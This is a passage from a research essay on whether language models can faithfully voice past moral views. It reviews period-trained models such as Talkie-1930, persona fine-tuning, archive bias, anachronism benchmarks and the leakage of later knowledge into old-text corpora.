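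Researchers can also intervene while the model is running. *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steers a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, towards a chosen era. The eras named in the paper include Old and Early Modern English, so this method looks most promising for style.

Training on constructed scenes takes more work and changes the model's parameters. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Socrates. Working mostly from Wikipedia pages, they had GPT-3.5 list scenes that had probably occurred in each character's life and write them as scripts, with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model for each character, on 1,400 to 2,200 scenes.

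They also included "protective experiences", scenes in which somebody keeps asking about a thing the character could not have known, and the character is bewildered. Fewer than 100 of these scenes per character were enough to teach the model to feign ignorance of topics the scenes didn't cover. When the researchers asked for a sorting program in Python, the Beethoven trained without these scenes answered, while the one trained with them said he didn't understand. ChatGPT, playing Beethoven from a prompt alone, denied knowing Python but then compared composing music to arranging the elements of a sorting algorithm.

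Protective experiences therefore work well for keeping out later facts, but Shao and colleagues admit that the trained characters "struggled to reflect the values of the character". They suggest that the answers may have been too short to show values. The training scenes may also have contributed, because a modern model invented the private thoughts in them and could have given Socrates modern motives. Protective scenes against modern morals would be hard to write. A writer can easily list inventions that a mill owner had never heard of, but would also have to recognise the modern reasons that tend to slip in when he explains himself.

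### Whether a part can override the defaults

All these methods act on a model whose defaults are modern, and they may change what it states without changing what it assumes. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, show this with the date. They told a small model that the current year was some other year between 1900 and 2250. A version trained with such instructions gave the right year 94.6% of the time when asked. They also looked at how it continued phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" implies that 1960 is past and "will" implies that it is still to come. By this measure the model moved to the right year only 1.7% of the time, and its tenses always implied a year between 2019 and 2030. Several larger models did better, but none succeeded for more than 53.3% of the years. Verb tense is not a moral matter, but people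 rarely state their moral assumptions either, so a prompt may leave those in place too.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found a similar gap in models playing historical figures. The researchers used a probe, a simple program that estimates from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. A model playing Darwin will affirm that an invisible aether carries light, as people of his time believed. But prompting, examples and light fine-tuning barely changed how the model represented such claims. Fine-tuning moved the probe's score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). When the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned characters stood by their claims only 14.2% of the time.

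Defenders can reply that stronger methods do override the defaults. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried training the model for longer, using a written account of the character's worldview and the model's descriptions of itself in character. These characters stood by their period's beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe readings moved further. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared how three models represent hundreds of roles and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default assistant character. When they steered the activations slightly away from that character, the models took on other roles more fully.

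This is a good reply where the modern values come from post-training. It is weaker where they come from the training text, since the model learned all its other characters from that text too. Steering also has a drawback. When Lu and colleagues steered further, the models often became mystical and theatrical, which would make a historical persona a caricature.

Defenders might add that a model can voice a belief well without representing it as true. That would explain the probe readings, but the character still backs down too easily. By 1840 mill owners had spent a decade answering their critics in Parliament and the press, so one who gives up his case as soon as a visitor says experts disagree is an anachronism.

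## The case that no model recovers past minds

If a model could argue as well as a real Manchester mill owner of 1840 without ever using modern reasons, it would have learned his side from pamphlets, newspapers and parliamentary papers. The children in his mill appear in the parliamentary papers mostly as witnesses answering questions that gentlemen chose, so the model would have less evidence of what the children themselves thought.

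Some sceptics doubt that any model can recover what people in the past thought, however its builders train or prompt it. They argue that the archive is missing some voices, and that every reader brings their own outlook to a text. Finding more old text would help with the first problem but not the second, so each argument needs its own test.

### Whose opinions reach the training text

Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that literacy, genre and preservation bias the surviving texts that historical language models learn from.

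Surviving texts are an uneven record of what people thought about beating children in 1850. Nearly a third of bridegrooms and almost half of brides in England and Wales then signed the marriage register with a mark because they could not write their names. Few of those who could write ever published anything, and schoolchildren published least of all. The views in print also vary by genre, since a teachers' manual explains when a beating is justified, while a novel may show a master who enjoys it, as Dickens's *David Copperfield* does with Mr Creakle. A parent who slapped a child and thought no more about it had no reason to write it down. Libraries later kept bound treatises and sermons more carefully than handbills and cheap newspapers.

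Breen saw the result when he asked 70 copies of Talkie-1930 for their profession, age and home. The people they described were overwhelmingly male, a surprising number lived in London, and their professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. When he asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. A user who asks this model what people thought of the cane in 1930 may therefore get an answer that reflects the views of a London doctor in the 1860s.

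### Claims about texts, debates and populations

Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims. The example of corporal punishment shows how much more evidence a researcher needs at each step.

A textual claim is about patterns in writing. A researcher might find that a period-trained model, given the start of a sentence about a disobedient pupil, assigns a higher probability to "correction" as the next word than to "cruelty". This is evidence about the books the model was trained on. If those books span two centuries, the researcher still has to show that the pattern holds for 1850.

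A discursive claim is about the arguments people exchanged in public, and school discipline was much debated in the 1840s. Horace Mann, who ran the Massachusetts Board of Education, praised Prussian schools where he had not seen a teacher strike a pupil. Thirty-one Boston schoolmasters published a long reply in 1844, insisting that order in a school has to rest on authority. If a model voices a schoolmaster who reasons this way, it may have learned a real argument from the period. But models can also combine old ideas into arguments that nobody made, so the researcher needs to find the same reasoning in a dated text before attributing it to the period.

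If 80 out of 100 answers from a model approve of caning children, that figure measures how one program's output varies, not how many Victorians approved. To support a claim about a whole population, such as that most English parents in 1850 approved of beating children, a researcher would have to know how the views of people who wrote differed from everyone else's. Neither the training text nor any survey of the time can show this.

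Some researchers hope to make claims of this last kind. Göttlich and colleagues write that period-trained models could extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back in time in a rigorous, quantifiable way. Others who use the models are more careful. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had volunteers talk with Talkie-1930 to see whether the conversation changed their view of the past. The researchers state that such a conversation does not establish what people of the period believed.

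### Silences in the sources

The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) explains in *Silencing the Past* how such gaps arise. He identifies four moments, all affected by power, at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide afterwards what was significant.

The builders of a period-trained model repeat some of these steps when they choose which libraries to draw on and discard books that the scanning software transcribes badly. Training is then selective too, because a view that fills a thousand volumes affects the parameters far more than one that survives in a single letter.

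Trouillot's most troubling case is the Haitian Revolution of 1791–1804, in which the enslaved people of a French colony defeated their masters and founded a state. He argues that it was "unthinkable as it happened". Western observers could not conceive of such an event, so they treated it as insignificant in the sources they left. Digitising more of those sources would not correct this. A model trained on them could probably argue like a planter or a French abolitionist and still be unable to present the rebels as people acting for their own political reasons.

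A model that lost past people's reasons would also misdescribe what they did. Trouillot gives the example of workers who all stay at home. They might be on strike, or they might have agreed not to come in if it snowed. Whether it was a strike depends on their reasons, so an account of a strike has to quote or paraphrase the strikers. Similarly, a model that has only the masters' descriptions of an uprising may be able to voice it only as disorder.

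Colonial rule also affected which languages and authors reached the archive. At a workshop that Göttlich and colleagues organised in Zurich, a speaker named Ahmad argued that historical models inherit inequalities in which records survived, which ones libraries digitised, which languages dominate and who owns the computing infrastructure. Göttlich and colleagues report Ahmad's view that the models condense archives that are themselves products of history, and that the models risk reproducing colonial hierarchies.

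Some evidence supports parts of this case. Coetzee, in *Beyond the Readable Archive*, studies the African bead trade between 1500 and 1900. She finds plenty of material in travel writing, missionary records and merchants' accounts, but oral histories and sources by Africans are much harder to locate and digitise. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) finds very little content in Javanese on today's internet, though the language has more than 69 million speakers. Widely spoken languages with almost no digital presence are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas.

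Suppose someone asks a model to speak as a Javanese farmer of 1850, whom the Dutch colonial government required to grow export crops. The best-known moral attack on that system is *Max Havelaar*, an 1860 novel by a former Dutch official. The model might well have the farmer eloquently voice the objections of a guilty European. Every word could date from the right decades, so a check for anachronism would find nothing wrong.

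The same objection applies to Talkie-1930 in its own language. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, point out that much was never printed, that much of what was printed is not digitised, and that most digitised handwritten sources have not been transcribed. Five months before the model's release, Farr asked two of its developers what they would leave out of the training data and how they would acknowledge the gaps, and found them only vaguely interested. Polay and her co-authors think the team used whatever was easy to obtain.

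Their main example is a model's answer when asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It said no, because "black and white should be kept separate". Many white people in 1930 would have agreed, so a model that never said such things would sanitise the period. But the site presents the answer as coming from "an LM from 1930", which overlooks the people who opposed segregation at the time. That year W. E. B. Du Bois, a black scholar and former professor, was editing a widely read magazine that attacked it.

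Polay and colleagues criticise the developers for not using post-training to restrain bigoted output. This remedy would create a problem for a model meant to give a past era's morality in its own terms, because people living today would be deciding what the persona may think. Their better suggestion is that the site warn users that an answer is probably incomplete and at best a narrow perspective on the past.

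### How much the archive argument defeats

The archive argument succeeds against claims about populations. Without outside evidence, no amount of model output can show what share of parents approved of caning.

The case against recovering past minds mostly doesn't affect claims about public moral argument. To show that a reason was available in a period, a historian needs only one securely dated text that states it. Aquinas's list of objections to his own view of usury is such a text, even if hardly any friar accepted the objections. How many people could read doesn't matter either. A model that has learned the printed debate over school discipline can therefore voice a Boston schoolmaster of 1844 with some authority, because the schoolmasters set out their arguments themselves.

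The model is a less reliable guide to which argument was most common, because what survives in print depends on who could pay for printing and what libraries kept. It is a very poor guide to reasons that never reached print. If a user asks it to speak as an illiterate mother of 1850, it has to build her from what other people wrote about women like her. Trouillot argues that a writer who invents a massacre, makes up the documents and publishes the story as history has produced a fake, because history has rules about evidence that fiction does not. The simulated mother is harmless as fiction, but a researcher who quoted her as evidence of what mothers thought would break those rules.

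Breen suggests building personas of ordinary people from parish registers, court testimony, account books and estate inventories. He imagines a thousand French peasants, artisans and priests debating whether to overthrow the monarchy, though he grants that this would be structured speculation. These sources would widen the range of speakers, but an inventory lists what a shopkeeper owned and a register records when he married, and neither shows why he thought anything right or wrong. Court testimony sometimes includes such reasons, given in answer to a lawyer's questions.

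### Whether historians are any better placed

Defenders of the models can reply that historians work from the same partial archive, and nobody concludes that history is impossible. Ted Underwood makes a version of this reply in an essay for Startwords, a digital humanities journal. He writes that historians rarely have access to minds and work mostly with texts and other traces. They already find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which had no single author with a clear purpose. He is therefore untroubled by the complaint that language models only recombine the forms in their training data.

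Historians can't reach past minds directly either, so it is unreasonable to demand that a model do so. This does not show that models use the archive as well as historians do. The philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood thought that what historians do with their authorities is "not to believe them but to criticize them". A historian who reads a headmaster's claim that his boys were grateful for the cane will ask who was meant to read it. Training includes no such check. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the headmaster's sentence more likely, whether or not he was sincere.

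Historians also learn from what is missing. Polay and colleagues mention scholars who have mapped enslaved people's lives from colonial ledgers and reconstructed Indigenous histories from oral tradition and the margins of colonial documents. A historian reading a property ledger may notice that two names always appear together until one is sold, which suggests a family that the compiler did not mean to describe. Trouillot rearranged evidence from known sources to recover the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution.

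A historian can also read undigitised papers. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* notes that archive-search programs reach only the documents that somebody chose to digitise. The same limit applies to a model's training text. When the evidence runs out, a careful historian says so, while a model playing a persona may answer just as fluently as before.

Modern models have a slight advantage here because they can learn from testimony that came to light later, such as Anne Lister's diary. In 1936–38 interviewers for the Federal Writers' Project, an American government programme, took down more than 2,300 accounts from people who had been enslaved. But the speakers were old by then and most of the interviewers were white, so even these accounts show slavery as seen from the 1930s. A user who relies on them sees the past partly through later interpretation.

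### Rethinking a thought and fusing horizons

Collingwood believed that a historian could recover past thought, but he argues in *The Idea of History* that this takes more than knowing what the words mean. A historian who reads an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of late Roman laws, must see the situation as the emperor saw it, work out what else he could have done, and follow the reasons for his choice. In doing so, the historian re-enacts the emperor's thought. Understanding Aquinas on usury would likewise mean starting from the belief that people use up money by spending it, then seeing why a charge for its use seemed puzzling and why the easier answers failed.

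Collingwood went further and held that the historian's act of thinking can be the same act as the original. One objection is that a modern reader who grasps a proof in Euclid performs a new act that merely resembles Euclid's. Collingwood answers that a person can think something, let his attention wander for three seconds and take up the same thought again. If three seconds don't make it a different act, he asks, why should two thousand years, or a different thinker? Robson (2024) reports in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History* that almost all the philosophers who have discussed this claim have rejected it. The weaker idea, that someone today can follow the same reasoning from the same premises, is enough for judging a model.

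Collingwood's account works better for moral reasons than for moral feelings. He accepts that a pure sensation or feeling passes and cannot return. A model, or a historian, might reconstruct a schoolmaster's argument for the cane, but not what it was like to hear a boy cry and feel sure that one was doing right. Much of everyday morality consists of such feelings, and a persona built only from arguments will omit them or make them up.

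Göttlich and colleagues cite Collingwood in support of their models, which they see as putting his method into practice, but one of his conditions counts against them. Collingwood says that re-enacting a thought is history only if the person doing it knows that the thought belongs to someone else in the past. A period-trained model that continues an 1850 sermon does not distinguish itself from the preacher. Its output is closer to a new period document of doubtful origin, which the user must then rethink and criticise. A modern model can at least be made to explain how the preacher's premises differ from present ones before it speaks for him.

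Gadamer doubted that anyone can step into the past in the way Collingwood describes. In *Truth and Method*, Gadamer (1960) calls everything a person can see from a particular vantage point a *horizon*. People start from assumptions handed down by their own time, many of which they never notice. A reader who imagines another person's situation has to bring himself into it, because he is the one imagining it. No past culture was ever sealed off either, because horizons shift as people move, and the present horizon formed out of earlier ones. Understanding is therefore always a *fusion of horizons*, in which the reader projects a past horizon and joins it to his own.

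One of Gadamer's examples is the translator, who has to play down one feature of a text to bring out another, however faithful he tries to be. A model that speaks for Aquinas in modern English faces the same choice. It can translate *inaequalitas* as "inequality" and risk a modern misreading, or as "imbalance" and lose the connection with Aquinas's wider account of justice.

If Gadamer is right, keeping modern text out of the training data does not give users unmediated access to the past. People living now chose the corpus and the cutoff date. Even if the model's answer contained nothing modern, the user would still understand it from a present-day horizon.

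### A conversation that never took place

Underwood and colleagues apply Gadamer's idea to chatbots in their 2025 study of anachronism. No authentic conversation between 1914 and the present exists, so they conclude that developers may have to compromise between authenticity and fluent conversation, whether they teach a model trained on old text to converse or a modern model to imitate an older voice.

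Suppose a user asks a schoolmaster of 1850 whether caning is child abuse. A real schoolmaster would have known the words "child" and "abuse", but not the modern category, which suggests lasting psychological harm and a duty on the state to intervene. The most authentic reply might be puzzlement, but a chatbot that often replied that way would be useless. The model might therefore silently treat the question as one about cruelty, and have the schoolmaster explain that just correction, given without anger, is not cruel. That answer is sensible, but the user may believe that the schoolmaster considered the charge of child abuse and rejected it. The model could make this misunderstanding less likely by having him restate the question in his own terms before he answers.

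Gadamer gives no support for the idea that this need for compromise excuses the mistakes models make. He requires interpreters to guard against "arbitrary fancies" and unnoticed habits of thought, to keep revising their first guesses against the text, and to take the meaning of words from the usage of the author's time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* describes him as a critic of relativism. In their preface to *Truth and Method*, his English translators distinguish mistakes caused by a translator's limited learning from the shift between times and cultures that any translation involves.

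Experiments also show that much of the anachronism is avoidable. When Underwood and colleagues asked experts whether machine-written passages were plausible for a writer in 1914, the experts accepted 48% of those from GPT-4o-mini and 80% of those from the same model after fine-tuning on period text. The passages covered many subjects, from Alsace to tropical disease, so the experiment did not specifically test moral views. But if interpreting the past from the present made these errors unavoidable, fine-tuning should not have removed so many of them. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues also found progress, although no model is fully persuasive yet.

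It is harder to say where avoidable error ends. The experts in the 2025 study agreed with one another 79.4% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and some of the difficult cases concerned attitudes. Every expert would see an error if a schoolmaster of 1850 cited research on child development, but they might well disagree about how much doubt he should show or how often he should mention God, and schoolmasters' surviving writings would support more than one answer.

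## Do modern values show through when a modern model plays the part?

Modern values often do show through, although researchers have measured this much better for style and factual knowledge than for morals. The most direct test is the 2025 study of anachronism by Underwood and colleagues, which produced the expert ratings described above. It tested two older models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues found newer models more persuasive.

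### Guessing the date of a machine's prose

The researchers had GPT-4o continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. The prompt gave the date, told the model to keep the same style and supplied either one or twenty examples of period prose. People are poor at dating short passages, so the researchers evaluated the results with another language model, trained on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a passage was published.

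To compare the estimated dates of the continuations with those of real passages, the researchers used a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of dates, written as probabilities, and M is their average, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) averages, over dates drawn from P, the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability for each date to M's. The result is 0 when the two sets match exactly. When they don't overlap at all, it is 1 with base-2 logarithms or about 0.69 with natural ones. In effect, it measures how much the estimated date of a passage would help someone guess whether a machine wrote it.

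| Model | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914, trained only on period books | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

The judge dated most of GPT-4o's prose to the twenty-first century, and the extra examples did not help. When GPT-4o continued the 1913 passage on cold light, for instance, it recommended the technique for "wildlife and candid human photography".

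Fine-tuning almost removed the difference. But the judge probably relies on coarse features of style, so it would accept a modern moral argument written in Edwardian prose.

### What expert readers still noticed

For a harder test, Underwood and colleagues picked 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One described Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and another discussed beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that many doctors then blamed on a fungus. Some described places outside Europe and made racial generalisations, which is the closest the study came to moral views. The researchers wrote a question to fit each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, and tested it only on questions it had not seen.

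Three experts judged how plausible the answers were for 1914. GPT-4o-mini scored 48% before fine-tuning and 80% after it, while the larger GPT-4o scored 64.2%. The scores are probably too high for the models that had only a prompt, because disclaimers didn't lower them, and up to 20% of outputs contained one, depending on the model.

The experts found the task hard and often had to look things up. They could look up what doctors believed about beriberi, but not how ethnocentric a plausible writer of 1914 should be. An expert who misjudges the right level of prejudice will reward a caricature or a sanitised answer. No one rated the authentic passages, so nobody knows whether real prose from 1914 would have scored much above 80%.

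Underwood and colleagues therefore gave new experts four unlabelled answers to each question and asked them to pick the authentic one. They chose correctly 56% of the time. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. The experts could still tell the fine-tuned model's answers from authentic ones, but it fooled them quite often. The researchers did not score attitudes separately from facts and style, so the experts may have noticed modern values or something else.

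### Later meanings and later events

In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much modern knowledge survives fine-tuning. They divided books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into five periods between 1750 and 1940. For each period, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a modern base model, and trained small models from scratch on the same 10 million tokens.

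They then took example sentences from the Oxford English Dictionary, which gives the year when each sense of a word first appeared, and removed the word from the end. A model of the years 1750–1820 should often supply the missing word if its sense existed by 1820, and should usually fail if the sense came later. Fittschen and colleagues defined leakage as the share of later senses for which the right word was among the model's 100 most likely answers. Strong models guess more words correctly whatever the date of the sense, so the researchers also divided this share by the model's success rate on the earlier senses.

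The fine-tuned models leaked more than those trained from scratch, even after this correction. For example, one sentence needed the word "pound" in a sense connected with cars. The model fine-tuned on texts from 1750–1820 ranked it first, while the one trained from scratch on the same texts ranked it very unlikely. Some correct guesses are not evidence of leakage. Both models could supply "silver" for a silver medal because the sentence also mentioned gold.

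Moral words change meaning too. In 1820 "discrimination" mainly meant the ability to tell things apart, and a magistrate could be praised for it. A modern model fine-tuned on novels of that time may still associate the word with injustice.

Prompts leave later knowledge in place too. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* also tested pretended cutoffs on the meanings of words, and the models succeeded on about 70% of those tests. For example, with a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. Questions that a later event affected only indirectly offered two answers, one that fitted the pretended date and one that fitted later knowledge, so random guessing would have succeeded about half the time. The models succeeded on only 19.2%, so they were evidently still using later knowledge.

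The results depend on the choice of questions. With the same instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of all the indirect questions but on 50.5% of those that Asai and colleagues kept, which every model they tested could answer correctly without the instruction. They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 wars, battles and other events had ever happened, while it was supposed to pretend that its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. It should always have answered no, but it did so 72% of the time with a simple instruction and 89.5% with their best prompt.

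None of these questions is about right and wrong, so they bear on moral views only through the expectations behind a moral judgment, such as the ruin the mill owner warns of.

### How much of a character comes from the persona

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a persona contributes to a character's choices by removing it and seeing what changes. The study used 40 stories and six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the stories are English-language magazine stories from 2026, many of them science fiction, fantasy or horror. The other half are Chinese drama scripts. These include some period and war pieces, but the collection as a whole is not mainly historical.

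The researchers stopped each story partway through, turned its main characters into personas and had a model play them from there. Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, a judging model rated the action on a five-step scale of forcefulness: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line with tactics such as threats, theft or deception. It also judged which steps suited the persona. The researchers then replayed the moment with the persona reduced to a name, a location and factual memories.

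On about three choices in four, the model without the persona took an action that the persona would have accepted. The persona demonstrably changed how forceful the action was on fewer than one choice in five. The true share could be higher, because the persona had already influenced the story up to that point.

The default was more cautious than the persona called for on about one choice in six, and more forceful on about one in ten. When a persona called for behaving badly, the character did so 80% of the time, compared with 66% when the persona was absent.

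Zhang and colleagues also interviewed the characters during the stories. The characters described their own knowledge, relationships and values accurately, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. But a character's score on traits and values did not predict how much the persona affected its choices. One character, Isolde, was written to put her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview, but when acting in character meant using force, she made the same cautious choice that the model made without the persona.

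A historical persona could fail in the same way. A model playing a Virginia planter might defend slavery fluently when questioned, then let a runaway go when the story requires a decision. Researchers who only interview the persona would miss this. But caution is not a specifically modern value, and many people in the past avoided confrontation. *ANIMASK* therefore shows how strongly a model's defaults persist, but not that they make characters more modern.

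Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sorted characters by morality in *Too Good to be Bad*, whereas *ANIMASK* sorts choices by forcefulness. They had models play 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains, and a judging model took points off for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed but good characters, at 3.14, and selfish ones, at 2.71. The models were worst at deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression.

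Yi and colleagues blame safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful output. This is plausible, but they tested only finished models, not versions without this training. The result also applies imperfectly to history, because many people whose views now seem appalling did not think of themselves as villains. A planter might have considered himself a kind master and a good Christian. A model may make him crudely aggressive if it treats him as a villain, or give him modern opinions if it treats him as a decent man.

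### A murder in Vienna

*ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer, 2025) used a real historical setting but made the models narrators rather than characters. Visitors to a Vienna exhibition played time travellers who arrive in June 1936 to find out why the philosopher Moritz Schlick was murdered. Five models ran the game from the same prompt, with instructions to keep as close as possible to the historical facts.

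The models usually named the right murderer, a former student called Johann Nelböck, but they also included people who were already dead, such as the physicist Ernst Mach. ChatGPT's account of the motive stressed right-wing ideology. When the researchers had Grok and Mistral check a record of ChatGPT's game for accuracy, both put more weight on personal grievances and mental illness.

Historians still debate why Nelböck killed Schlick. Nelböck believed that Schlick was having an affair with a woman he wanted himself, and doctors had diagnosed him with schizophrenia. At his trial he claimed that Schlick had promoted "a treacherous Jewish philosophy", probably hoping for a lighter sentence. A model that plays Nelböck has to give some reason for the killing, and different models may give different reasons. But ChatGPT was telling a story while the other two were checking one, so the difference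 may come partly from the task.

The researchers measured the tone of 115 opening scenes from nine models, but they did not measure moral views. Claude's and DeepSeek's scenes were negative on average, while GPT-4o's and Mistral Large's were very positive, although the scene was set in a city under a dictatorship a week before a murder. The games also did not always protect players from the politics of the time. One visitor was shocked to find she had become the leader of a Nazi group and could not change course.

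### Chatbots that apologise

The best-known examples come from commercial apps. In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer, released Historical Figures, which used the language model GPT-3 to simulate 20,000 people. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reports that the app's version of Henry Ford, the car manufacturer, called his antisemitic articles "wrong and offensive" and said he deeply regretted them. Vice quotes the simulated Ford as adding, "I have always believed in equality for everyone". In an article excerpted on Bunk, the app's Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, also expresses regret for what he did.

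The simulated Ford's regret has some historical basis. In 1927, while settling a libel suit, the real Ford signed a public apology for the articles in his newspaper and claimed he had not known what it was printing. A simulated Ford of 1928 could therefore apologise, whether or not the real one meant it, but a simulated Ford of 1921 could not. The simulated Ford's claim that he had always believed in equality does not fit either date.

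The app was also inconsistent. Its Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, answered, "No, I do not support slavery", according to the technology site Futurism. Ingram's *AI bot that lets you chat with Jesus, Hitler* reports that when NBC News tried the app, Davis called slavery "a necessary institution for maintaining order in the South". The second answer correctly has Davis support slavery, but its reason sounds more defensive than the real Davis, who told the Confederate Congress in April 1861 that slavery had improved the enslaved people themselves. The app's Hitler made both errors at once, calling the murder of the Jews "a terrible mistake" and also necessary.

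These cases show that softening happens, but not how often. Users and journalists shared the most striking answers, and nobody counted the rest. GPT-3 is also long out of date. Chadda told Ingram that he deleted any response he detected as racist, sexist or hateful, so the answers users saw would have been milder than the model's output.

In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann found that SchoolAI's classroom chatbot of Anne Frank avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. Futurism quotes it as replying, "Instead of focusing on blame", before turning to something more positive. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) attributes the problem to the company's own instructions, which told the chatbot to keep answers short, stay in character and stick to the theme of the lesson. When users asked "Who killed you?", it said that she died of illness in a concentration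 camp and suggested focusing on a better future.

After the change, the chatbot names Bergen-Belsen, and a note in brackets explains that the Nazi regime was responsible. Separating the note from the persona's speech is sensible because it shows students which words are supposed to be hers. But the new answer also says that she "believed in the goodness of people". The real Anne Frank wrote something similar in July 1944. In May of that year she had also written that people have an urge to destroy and kill, which fits an uplifting lesson less well. The play based on her diary, which opened on Broadway in 1955, already ended with the hopeful line. The model might therefore have learned to favor that line from decades of writing about her, rather than from anything its developers did to make it pleasant.

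### Three possible causes and how to separate them

A historical persona may sound modern because the model learned from modern text, a problem that training on text from the period addresses. It may also sound modern because post-training gave the model modern values, which different post-training addresses. If the cause is a rule that makes the model refuse or add a disclaimer, an app developer may be able to fix it by changing a setting.

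Refusals and disclaimers are the easiest signs of a modern model to recognise. In Jahrmann and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 refused three times to take part in a game about murder. Education Week (2025) describes an Agatha Christie chatbot that, when asked about Marvel films, said it had to stay focused on being Christie as she was in her lifetime. Christie could never have said this, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone. A persona that apologises in character is more misleading, because a student may take the apology as historical.

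Most of the studies cannot separate the other two causes, modern training text and post-training. Fittschen and colleagues started from a base model, so the leakage they found must come from modern text, but they tested only the meanings of words. GPT-4o's prose may have looked recent because of modern books or because of the chatbot manner it acquired in post-training, and fine-tuning could have reduced either. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing a persona reveals the default of a model that has already had post-training, not what it learned from text alone.

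A better experiment would compare three versions of one modern model that differ only in their post-training: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions and hold a balanced conversation but not to refuse or add warnings, and the finished commercial version. The experiment would also need a period-trained model of the same size and design, such as Talkie-1930, which already has a modern counterpart. Since a base model can only continue text, every model would get the same opening of a letter, perhaps from a Mississippi planter defending slavery to his brother in 1860.

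Historians who did not know which model had written which letter would record refusals and disclaimers, then score the verdict and the reasons separately. They would check each reason against dated texts by people in the planter's position. The results should differ according to the cause:

| Main cause | Where the modern values should appear |
|---|---|
| Modern training text | In the modern base model, but not in the period-trained one |
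| Values from post-training | In the version that follows instructions, but not in the base model |
| Refusals and disclaimers | Only in the finished version, and mostly outside the planter's own argument |

The experiment should include speakers whose moral conclusions people now share. Many abolitionists of 1860 argued that slavery was a sin for which God would punish the nation. There is no obvious reason why safety training would soften this view, so a model that has an abolitionist argue mainly from personal autonomy is probably drawing on modern text. Journalists would probably miss this error because the answer would sound admirable.

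A recent base model may have absorbed the values that chatbots learn in post-training, because chatbots have written a lot of the text posted online since late 2022. Researchers would get a cleaner comparison from a base model whose training data ends before then.

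## Does training on old text keep the present out?

A period-trained model can serve as the control in such an experiment only if its training included little from later times. Builders have kept out most later facts, although every team that searched carefully has found some that got in. Later values are harder to exclude, because a model can learn them from conversational training that contains no facts from after the cutoff date.

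### How later text gets into a collection of old books

Libraries and scanning companies add their own words to old books. Luo and colleagues point out that TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". The phrase shows that these additions were not fully removed from the training text, but it expresses no moral view.

Later documents misdated as old do more damage. Luo and colleagues filtered their Harvard texts by the main date in the library record, which for a journal or series may be the year of its first volume, so later volumes could pass the filter. TypewriterLM, whose training text should stop in 1913, generated a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in November 1918. The researchers traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882.

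An early version of the model also answered a question about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The answer gave the date and praised the law for having "expanded freedom of choice by eliminating barriers to access" to services. Few books from 1913 would have contained that defense of desegregation, so the leak introduced a modern reason for supporting the law as well as a modern fact.

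Talkie-1930 has similar gaps. In an example published by Levine and colleagues, it names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists three of his New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. In their text, the researchers attribute this knowledge to an earlier, smaller version of the model, but in a caption they attribute it to the released one. They add that the released model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. For moral questions, modern introductions in reprints are a particular risk, because someone who reprints a planter's diary in 1970 is likely to give his own opinion of the planter.

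### Measuring surprise

Nobody can read billions of words to look for leaks, so researchers also test the finished model. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events of 1700–2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave each model a short lead-in asking what it thought of an event, then the event's description and year, and calculated how improbable the model found the description and year:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

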